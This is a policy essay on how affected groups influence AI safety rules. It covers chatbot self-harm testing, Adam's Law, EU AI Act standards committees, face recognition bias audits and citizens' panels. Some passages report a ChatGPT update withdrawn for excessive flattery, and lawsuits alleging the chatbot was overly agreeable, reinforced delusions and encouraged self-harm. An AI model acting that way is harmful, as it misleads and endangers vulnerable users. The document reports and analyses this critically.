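Companies already run tests that lawmakers could adapt. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's Responses in Sensitive Conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that a new model gave the desired kind of reply in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for its predecessor. Clinicians helped define a good reply, but OpenAI selected the conversations. If a law required a score of 91%, a company could reach it by choosing easier conversations. An outside body would have to choose the conversations and keep some of them secret so that companies could not train their models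 on them.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in 0.3% of such conversations, the chance that it gets through 1,000 independent test conversations without one is

0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05

A chatbot that gives a dangerous reply in 0.3% of conversations would get a perfect score on a test of 1,000 conversations about one time in 20. In 100,000 real conversations of the same kind, it would give a dangerous reply in about 300. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 conversations without a failure.

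The type of conversation tested matters as much as the number. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. A test that uses only short exchanges could therefore miss the most dangerous cases, just as a crash test with a child dummy seated well back from the airbag would miss most of the airbag's danger.

### Congress and the state lawsuits

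The U.S. House passed the KIDS Act 267 to 117 in June 2026. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the bill would require parental controls for AI chatbots and "reasonable policies" against various online harms to children. Its critics in the Senate want a stricter "duty of care" for social media platforms. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that a Senate committee advanced four proposals of its own in August, which left the two chambers with competing packages.

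Senators have also proposed bills specifically about chatbots. John Curtis and Adam Schiff want a federal framework for child safety and privacy, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports that a bill by Andy Kim and Jon Husted would stop companion chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children.

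Lawsuits by state attorneys general are another route to safety requirements. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states each sued OpenAI in state court under consumer protection law. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that the chatbot can reinforce delusions and encourage self-harm, and that the company misled the public about the product's safety. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders to change the product. Florida had filed a similar suit in June.

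These suits could give the parents what the legislature did not, because a judge can order OpenAI to make a particular change. But the order would not bind its competitors. The states also have their own priorities, and some want to restrict the development of self-improving AI until its developer shows that it is aligned with human values, which addresses a much broader hazard than the one the parents raised. All but one of the attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

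### Teenagers' access and privacy

In response to the states, OpenAI says that it already has age-specific protections that many competitors lack, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. It supported Adam's Law. In a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) pointed to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with stronger default protections, and to its public rules against romantic engagement with minors and against encouraging emotional dependence. It also argued for preserving teenagers' access, writing that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skills or productivity. That is a good reason not to ban chatbots for minors, but the same teenagers may also confide in chatbots.

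The company's support resembles the carmakers' support for the quiet-car law. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and warns that a patchwork of state laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. A company that expects a rule has reason to help write one it can accept. In *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, McQue (2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state laws to exempt some of their key products.

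Adam's Law turns off a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default for minors, with some exceptions allowed from age 16. One of OpenAI's arguments is that memory helps ChatGPT recognize worrying patterns. The law partly addresses this because its definition of memory excludes information the company needs to keep the child safe.

Privacy advocates object more strongly to age checks. Under Adam's Law, a company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Phones will pass on an age range that the owner enters when setting up an account. For people who use a web browser, California's proposed regulations would accept a government ID, cryptographic proof of age or an estimate from a picture of the user's face, but not the user's own statement. Adults who want a chatbot without the children's protections may therefore have to prove their age. Cryptographic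 proof would reveal the least, because it can confirm that someone is an adult without disclosing anything else.

Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, makes a similar objection to the KIDS Act. The bill doesn't explicitly require age checks, but he expects companies to collect more personal data to avoid liability. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) argues that another federal bill would impose a single approach on parents who disagree about how their children should use AI.

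Teenagers and their parents may also have different interests. A teenager who fears a parent's reaction may stop telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts if it might alert the parent. Adam's Law lets companies withhold an alert that risks serious harm to the child, but a company may know too little about the family to judge that risk. Bereaved parents who campaign are unlikely to give this problem much weight, because they wish somebody had alerted them.

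### Face recognition and the researchers who tested it

Software that estimates age from a face may be less accurate for some groups than others, a problem researchers had already found in other face-analysis software. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well three companies' products classified faces as male or female, using 1,270 photographs of legislators from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 20.8% to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, depending on the company. The average error rates, about 6 to 12%, had hidden this difference.

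Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Face++ and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not tested, had an error rate of 31.4%, but it is only a rough comparison because the researchers had no earlier figure for it. No law had required the improvements, so publicity probably contributed.

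In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, examined 189 algorithms for recognizing individual people, a different task from classifying faces. False positives, in which software matches two different people, were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups as for others. Many American algorithms had higher false positive rates for Asian and Black faces than for white faces. Some database-search algorithms had similar rates across groups, which shows that large gaps are avoidable.

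NIST continues to test new algorithms and publishes their error rates by sex, age and region of birth. Large gaps can persist in systems that officials use. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested an algorithm that police used to search a national database, and the results were published in December 2025. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false match 0.04% of the time for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

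Virginia's 2022 statute on police use of face recognition requires an algorithm to score at least 98% "true positives" in a NIST test, a threshold the legislature chose itself. A true positive means finding the right person when that person is in the database. The threshold therefore does not limit how often the software picks out an innocent person who looks similar, which is the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest. The statute also requires "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, without saying how small a variation must be. An algorithm with the gaps the British laboratory found could meet the 98% threshold, and an official would have to decide whether its variations were minimal.

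In 2020, Washington State required companies that supply face recognition to public agencies to let outsiders test it for unfair differences between groups. Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get written consent before collecting face scans, a rule that protects people even when the software is accurate.

A few researchers, more than an organized affected group, made unequal error rates a public issue. Buolamwini, a Black woman whose own face some software had failed to detect, belonged to the group at risk and founded the Algorithmic Justice League. Civil liberties groups then campaigned for limits and helped individuals such as Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested in 2020 after a face search wrongly linked him to a theft. In a 2024 settlement that the American Civil Liberties Union helped negotiate, the police agreed not to arrest people based solely on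 such a search. The settlement reduced the harm that a false match could do, although it did not make the software more accurate and binds only Detroit's police.

### What the actors' union won

Film and television actors already had a union, SAG-AFTRA, when studios began to make digital copies of performers. The union struck for 118 days in 2023, partly because actors feared that studios would scan them once and reuse the copy without paying them. The strike is one of the clearest cases of affected people winning exact contract wording on the use of AI, although the wording addressed lost work and control over one's own likeness rather than product safety.

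Under the contract that ended the strike, a producer needs an actor's consent to make or use a digital replica, and must provide a "reasonably specific description of the intended use". Agreeing to appear in one film therefore does not by itself let the studio put a replica of the actor in the next. In 2024 the union sponsored a California law that applies nearly the same words to people outside the union. Under that law, a contract clause that allows a replica to replace someone's work without such a description is unenforceable unless a lawyer or a union represented that person.

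The strike gave actors power that chatbot users lack, because studios could not easily make films without them. SAG-AFTRA also had members, staff and money before the problem arose, which in Olson's theory removes much of the difficulty of organizing. But consent is weaker protection for actors who need the job, and some members opposed the contract because a producer could still decline to hire an actor who refused to be copied. About 78% of voting members approved the contract.

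### Obstacles to organizing

Most people harmed by AI systems have no such organization and may not know that they need one. Williams found out about the face search because the police showed him the photographs. When hiring software ranks an applicant too low, the applicant usually gets only a rejection or no answer. Even if the software rejects qualified deaf applicants twice as often as others, each of them sees only their own result. Discovering the pattern requires the results for many applicants, and the employer or the software company holds those records.

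AI products also change after testing. A car keeps the same airbag for years, while a company can alter a chatbot for all its users overnight. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. OpenAI had tested the update before release, but not specifically for flattery. Adam's Law requires a new risk assessment before a company releases any update that "materially changes" how a chatbot functions or performs. The company first decides for itself whether an update meets that standard, and several minor updates could add up to a major change.

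The parents' campaign shows that affected groups can sometimes overcome these obstacles. The Raines sued about four months after their son's death, and California passed Adam's Law, named after him, 17 months after he died. By comparison, the driveway death of Cameron Gulbransen in 2002 led to a federal law in 2008 and a rule in 2014. California moved faster partly because a state legislature can act more quickly than Congress and NHTSA together, and because Adam's Law did not have to wait for a technical test.

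The parents also had advantages that a rejected job applicant lacks. They knew that something terrible had happened, and some could read the conversations on their child's phone. Many other parents had already organized over harm from social media, so journalists and lawmakers were used to hearing from such families when the chatbot cases began. A memorial in Los Angeles in February 2026 displayed pictures of 50 children who had died because of online harm.

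Most of the new rules have not taken effect, and nobody has yet shown that they reduced self-harm. Evidence of their effects will come largely from the companies. From July 2027, Adam's Law will require them to keep some conversations that indicate serious self-harm by a child, or a risk of it, for at least three years. These records will help families in court, but researchers would also need to know how many children had similar conversations and came to no harm. The requirement does not cover adults' conversations, although some of the families suing OpenAI lost adult relatives.

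## Representing affected people where AI rules are written

California let companies choose how to measure a chatbot's safety. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, leaves much of that detail to a standards committee, JTC 21. An affected group that wants to change a test procedure for AI in Europe therefore has to influence a committee that publishes neither its minutes nor its membership list.

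### From the Act to a technical standard

The Act puts most of its duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who receives welfare benefits. Companies that provide these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. But the Act does not define how much bias is too much or what level of risk is "acceptable". Companies will also assess most high-risk systems themselves, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

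Companies may work out their own way of meeting these duties, but following a harmonised standard is safer, because the law then presumes that they comply. The European Commission, the EU's executive, requested such standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of the national standards organizations of 34 countries. The two bodies had set up a joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its working groups draft the standards, the national members vote on them, and the Commission decides whether to cite the finished versions in the EU's Official Journal. A standard has no legal effect under the Act until it is cited there.

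Both the Commission and the national members have rejected standards. The Commission found an existing international standard on AI management unsuitable because it dealt with risks to the organization, while the Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 wrote its own draft on quality management, which failed its first vote in January 2026. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), the draft had too little support both by number of members and by population-weighted vote, and it drew 1,288 comments. On October 14 a standard on quality management became the first for the Act to appear in the Official Journal.

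The standard on managing bias, which matters most to minorities, is still a draft. It will help determine how companies test their systems for bias and what counts as fair. Napolitano (2026) reports in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* that the draft opened for public comment in October 2026.

### Who may speak and who may vote

A 2012 EU regulation on standards gives special status to organizations that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. These are called Annex III organizations, after the annex that lists the criteria they must meet. (The AI Act has an unrelated Annex III, which lists high-risk uses.) The table shows what the four organizations do in JTC 21 and their average yearly EU grants, according to the European Commission in February 2026. The grants support all their work on standards, not only AI.

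| Organization | Interest | Role in JTC 21 | Average grant per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small firms | Leads the working group on risk and quality management | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in every working group | €1.37 million |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environment | Mostly monitors the work | €833,000 |
| European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) | Workers | Leads a task group on inclusiveness | €366,000 |

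The largest grant goes to the organization for small firms, some of which make AI systems. Their interest in a standard that is cheap to follow can conflict with the interests of the people those systems assess.

CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), a set of slides for people who run standards committees, explains what the four organizations may do. Their experts have the same rights as other experts in a working group but are observers in the full technical committee. When a draft goes to a vote, the organizations can comment and submit a favorable or unfavorable opinion, which the 34 national members can read before they vote. Only the national members' votes count toward the result. By contrast, a consumer representative on an American committee under ANSI's rules has at least one vote.

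ETUC, which wrote part of the slides, says the opinion is "nice to have" but has "limited teeth", and rarely uses it. It could try to win votes through the national members, but it does not have an expert in each of the 34 countries. It has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for all its work on standards, plus 14 to 17 experts on committees. Before joining a committee, it asks whether it can afford to stay for several years. Unlike a company that sells AI, a union cannot recover that cost through sales.

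### Where disabled people and ethnic minorities fit

No Annex III organisation specifically represents disabled people or ethnic minorities. ANEC can speak for disabled people as consumers, and ETUC as workers. But these categories leave out some of the people with most reason to worry about bias. An asylum seeker is neither a customer nor an employee of the authority that uses AI to help assess their application. The same is true of someone whom police misidentify using face recognition.

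Other organizations in JTC 21 include Equinet, a network of public bodies that deal with discrimination, the children's rights group 5Rights, and Algorithm Audit, a nonprofit that examines algorithms. In the UN committee's terms, most of these are organizations *for* people at risk rather than *of* them. CEN-CENELEC's *INCLUSIVENESS as a common objective in AI standardization* (2024) calls for a balance among groups including industry, academics, public authorities, small firms, consumers, trade unions and "other relevant NGOs". No rule reserves a seat for disabled people on JTC 21, whereas US law does so on the Access Board.

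An organization of disabled people could apply to join as a partner or liaison body. According to ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects*, such bodies can attend meetings and submit technical proposals, but mostly without a vote. The group could also join its country's standards organization and ask for a place in the national delegation, though this route may be hard to find. Eight of the 14 member states surveyed in the European Commission's *NSBs peer-review (including SMEs and civil society inclusiveness)* (2024) had no office or contact person to help small firms, civil society or academics take part in national standardisation.

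Disability organizations are also working on how governments apply the Act. Agence Europe's *European Disability Forum publishes new version of its guide to inclusive implementation* (2025) describes a guide to help organizations monitor the Act in their own countries. This work may be a sensible use of limited money because national authorities will do much of the enforcement. But they will often have to judge companies against the standards, so a gap in the bias standard could limit what they can do.

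### Two counts of the same committee

Corporate Europe Observatory searched online, largely on LinkedIn, and found 143 people who said they belonged to JTC 21. The committee's inclusiveness task group later surveyed the members, and the Commission cites the survey's results to answer the charge that industry dominates the committee.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own survey |
|---|---|---|
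| Date | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| People counted | 143 who mentioned the committee online | 146 who replied, of 195 eligible |
| Result | 55% from companies or consultancies, 16% from academia and think tanks, 9% from civil society | More than half from civil society, public authorities, academia and "independents" together |

Both results could be correct. The 55% consists of 54 people from companies and 24 from consultancies. If all the consultants had described themselves as independent, 89 of the 143 people (62%) would have counted as non-corporate.

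The difference could also come from who answered the survey. If the 195 eligible people divided as in the first count, 107 were from companies or consultancies and 88 from elsewhere. If 70 of the first group and 76 of the second replied, 52% of the 146 replies would have come from outside business. ETUC warns in its newsletter that the replies may not be representative. The membership may also have changed between the two counts. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025), the European Commission accepted that industry was still the majority among more than 200 registered experts.

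The number of members from Google depends on whether former employees are counted. Euronews (2025) reported at least three, while Corporate Europe Observatory had found at least one current employee and two recent former employees.

The survey's headline result also gives little information about civil society's share of a committee, because it combines civil society with three other categories. The result is consistent with a committee that has 6% from civil society and 45% from the other three categories, and also with one that has 30% from civil society.

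Neither count measures influence. A company with offices in several countries can join several national delegations, and consultants do not have to name their clients publicly. One expert described to Corporate Europe Observatory an apparent consensus among people from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager. Publishing each member's employer and clients would settle much of the argument, but the committee's code of conduct restricts what members may reveal about one another.

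### Six late drafts and a missing record

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. Under the plan in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts "for information and final comments". If the national members approved a draft at the public enquiry, where anyone can comment through them, CEN and CENELEC could skip the formal vote that normally follows. They would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version of the standard.

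The delay was a problem because companies needed the standards before their duties began. The European Commission has since announced that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect in July 2026 and extended the timelines.

But the faster procedure weakens the stages at which outsiders have the best chance of changing a text. Annex III experts have equal rights in the working groups, but much of the drafting moved from those groups to the small group. Skipping the formal vote also removes one of the two chances an Annex III organisation has to submit an opinion. And if a disability group found a flaw at the enquiry stage, companies might be able to rely on the flawed version until its replacement was ready.

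It is difficult to show that a civil society body has changed even one clause of these standards. The most promising candidate is a provision in the draft on risk management that explicitly includes consideration of vulnerable people's needs. ANEC or 5Rights might well have wanted this provision, but ETUC's newsletter does not credit anyone with it. Outsiders cannot compare successive drafts because CEN and CENELEC do not allow working documents to circulate outside the bodies involved. NHTSA, by contrast, had to explain its changes to the quiet-car rule publicly.

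There is clearer evidence that civil society changed the procedure. ETUC and SBS jointly started the inclusiveness task group in January 2023. The group ran the survey and publishes the newsletter, which has about 500 subscribers.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to apply rules like those for its own expert groups, including requirements to publish members' affiliations, consultants' clients and meeting minutes. When the Ombudsman opened her inquiry, she noted that the standards would involve "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones.

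The Commission replied that it did not know the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission also objected that its rules for expert groups require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude AI companies and their knowledge. This is a good reason not to copy all the rules, but publishing experts' affiliations would not exclude the companies.

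The Commission also argued that disclosing drafts and minutes could harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which earn money from standards. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest in access to finished harmonised standards outweighs such concerns, because these standards are part of EU law. The European Ombudsman pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the court had not decided whether the same applies to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

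On November 25, 2026, the European Ombudsman decided that there had been no maladministration (*How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them and was working to increase civil society's participation. But she encouraged it to press those bodies for more transparency and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). An ombudsman's suggestions are not binding, so the committee's records may stay closed.

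The complaint did make some information public. In its reply, the Commission listed the grants, reported the survey's main result and disclosed that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers.

Another opportunity to change the system opened in October 2026, when the Commission proposed a new regulation on European standardisation. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal is meant to cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four and to widen participation for smaller firms. Adach's *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (2026) notes that the proposal would repeal the existing regulation, which gives the Annex III organisations their status. Disability and minority groups could therefore ask the European Parliament and member states to add a category for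 these groups.

### Advice and paid seats

The AI Act created a forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The forum has commercial and non-commercial members and first met in June 2026. At its second meeting, in November, it elected one co-chair from each group, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The non-commercial co-chair works for a digital rights organization, and the commercial one works for a Portuguese AI company.

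The forum can advise but cannot veto a standard or require the Commission to follow its advice. It first met after the Commission had requested the high-risk standards in 2023 and revised that request in 2025. After two meetings, there is no evidence yet that it has changed a requirement. It may be more useful on newer questions such as AI companions, where the rules are much less settled. In November the Commission's AI Office asked members to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

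Funding groups to take part has a somewhat better record, at least for getting them heard. EU funding for the Annex III organisations grew from 2015 to 2023, and their participation in technical work also increased. The money probably helped, but the organisations also had more work to do because the EU was passing more laws that rely on standards. In 2025, ANEC used a foundation grant to set up a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries and train them in AI standardisation. These figures measure attendance and don't show whether the groups changed any standards.

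Affected groups need a vote, and they may also need funding to make use of it. The Annex III organisations have funding but cannot vote. A small national group could in theory influence its country's vote, but it may not be able to afford the membership fee. The FDA's patient representatives on cancer panels come closer to having both, although the panels only advise the agency.

### Citizens' panels and one seat in fifty

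The organizers of a citizens' panel choose members of the public by lot, give them evidence and time to discuss it, and ask them for recommendations. This avoids relying on organizations that can afford to attend meetings, but the panel's effect depends on what officials have agreed to do with the recommendations.

In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion more widely. The government called a referendum, and in 2018 about 66% of voters approved removing the constitutional ban. In France, 150 citizens produced 149 proposals on climate policy in 2020. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but the government rejected some and weakened others. Members later rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

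In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 people each discussed when an AI system should have to explain its decisions. The jurors generally preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases but wanted explanations in recruitment and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator drew on the results for its guidance, which advises organizations to fit explanations to the context. The juries seem to have influenced official advice, but not a binding requirement.

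A panel that reflects the population gives small minorities very few seats. If a minority makes up 2% of the population and a panel has 50 members, the expected number from the minority is

0.02 × 50 = 1

With purely random selection, the chance that the panel has no member from the minority is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

The panel has exactly one such member about 37% of the time and two or more about 26% of the time. It would need 149 members for a 95% chance of including at least one.

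The organizers of British Columbia's 2004 assembly on electoral reform selected a man and a woman from each of 79 districts. None of the 158 was Indigenous, so the organizers added two Indigenous members. Seats can be guaranteed for other groups in the same way, but minority members still have to persuade the rest of the panel. When a question mainly affects one minority, a separate panel drawn from that minority would reveal much more about what people in the group want.

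### Public input into a model's rules

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for training a chatbot. The two organizations called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Participants could propose statements and vote on other people's. They cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements.

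The researchers turned the statements with broad support into principles, trained a model on them, and compared it with a model trained on principles Anthropic had written. The two models performed about equally well on language and math tests. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test, including disability and race. That test uses multiple-choice questions to detect stereotypes, so the result does not show how the model treated disabled users in real conversations.

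The exercise changed an actual rule. One of the public's principles was that the model should be understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. In 2024 Anthropic said that, based on this research, it had added a principle on disability rights to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. But the company chose which idea to adopt, and could have adopted none.

A sample of 1,000 people does not remove the problem of small numbers. A 2% minority would have about 20 participants. Suppose all 20 support a protection for their group, and 45% of the other 980 participants agree. Support is then

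(20 + 441) / 1,000 = 46.1%

The minority's unanimous support raises the total by only 1.1 percentage points, and the proposal still falls short of a majority. The voting software is designed to keep a majority from dominating. It sorts participants into groups with similar opinions and identifies statements that every group supports. But it found only two groups, and a minority of 20 people would be unlikely to form its own, particularly if its members disagreed about most other questions.

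### A right to complain

Anyone who has grounds to think that a company has broken the AI Act can complain to a national authority. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act sets no deadline for a decision, unlike the US law on petitions for vehicle standards. The Act also allows qualified consumer organizations to sue on behalf of groups of people. These rights help enforce existing requirements more than create new ones.

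Complaints have produced findings of discrimination under older laws. The campaign group Global Witness investigated how Facebook showed job advertisements to men and women by buying advertisements and examining who received them. This revealed a pattern that individual women could not have seen. Napolitano reports that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that the system was discriminatory, and that France's equality regulator reached the same conclusion that October. However, the Dutch institute's rulings are not legally binding, and a finding of discrimination does not by itself show that the company fixed the system.

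### Results for each group

Requiring companies to test their systems separately for each group would reveal such patterns without anyone having to investigate. The AI Act already requires the technical documentation for a high-risk system to state its accuracy for the specific groups on which it is intended to be used. But companies give this documentation to the authorities on request and generally don't have to publish it. The Act also sets no maximum difference in accuracy between groups.

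Some evidence suggests that publishing test results leads to improvement. Companies' error rates for darker-skinned women fell after *Gender Shades* reported them, and NIST's published results by demographic group let buyers of face recognition compare products. Both depended on tests run by someone other than the companies.

New York City's experience with hiring software is less encouraging. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that requires employers who use certain automated tools to publish an annual independent audit. The audit must report how often the tool selects people of each sex and each race or ethnicity, but it need not cover disabled people. In 2024, Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough role in hiring to fall under the law, so a missing audit does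 not necessarily mean an employer broke it.

The city's rules also let an auditor leave a group out of the main comparison if it makes up less than 2% of the data. There is a statistical reason for this. Suppose a test includes 1,000 people, 20 of them from a 2% minority, and the software wrongly rejects 10% of that minority. The chance that the tester sees no wrong rejections among the 20 is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

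The software would appear flawless for the minority about one time in eight. But the tester can solve this by recruiting more people from the minority instead of leaving the group out. With 500 minority participants, the margin of error around the 10% rate would be less than 3 percentage points.

Recruiting 500 people is expensive, and someone has to decide which groups to test. A single result for all disabled people could mask a failure that affects only applicants who stammer in a video interview. Testers also need sensitive information about disability or ethnicity. The AI Act allows companies to use such data to detect bias in high-risk systems under strict safeguards, but people who have experienced discrimination may reasonably hesitate to provide it. An organized group can identify likely failures and recruit volunteers who trust it.

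### Approval without power

Critics argue that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without giving the people consulted any control over it. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein classed consultation as a form of tokenism if officials remain free to ignore what they hear. The criticism also applies to standards. In their statement on the six late drafts, CEN and CENELEC describe the decision as taken "in consultation with" Annex III organisations but do not say whether those organisations agreed. The Commission also cites the participation of ANEC, ETUC and 5Rights in defending the process. A group's participation can therefore strengthen a standard's claim to public support even if the group fails to change the text.

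Leaving also has drawbacks. An organization that withdraws loses access to the working documents and must wait for the public enquiry to see what the committee has written. By then the main choices may be hard to reverse. Publishing the organizations' objections beside each draft, with the committee's answers, would make readers less likely to mistake participation for agreement.

The Commission replies that technical drafting needs people who know how AI systems work, and many of them work for the companies that build those systems. Companies are also the main users of the standards and know which tests they can carry out. Without them, a committee could write a requirement that nobody can meet or a test that misses the main danger, as Virginia's legislature did when it set a passing mark for police face recognition.

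This is a strong argument for including industry, but a weaker one for letting a private committee make every choice. Engineers can explain how to measure the difference between two groups' error rates, but they can't determine from their expertise how large a difference the public should accept. Most of the experts consulted for *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute in Britain, saw prohibitive barriers to meaningful civil society participation in AI standards. The institute doubted that either the Act or the standards would answer the political questions, and urged policymakers to look at other institutions.

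For quiet cars, private engineers wrote the measuring procedure and a public agency set the passing mark. The same division is harder for AI because a public authority can set a passing mark only if the standard includes a result to measure, and many AI standards instead prescribe steps for a company to follow. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every required step for detecting bias and still have a system that causes harm.
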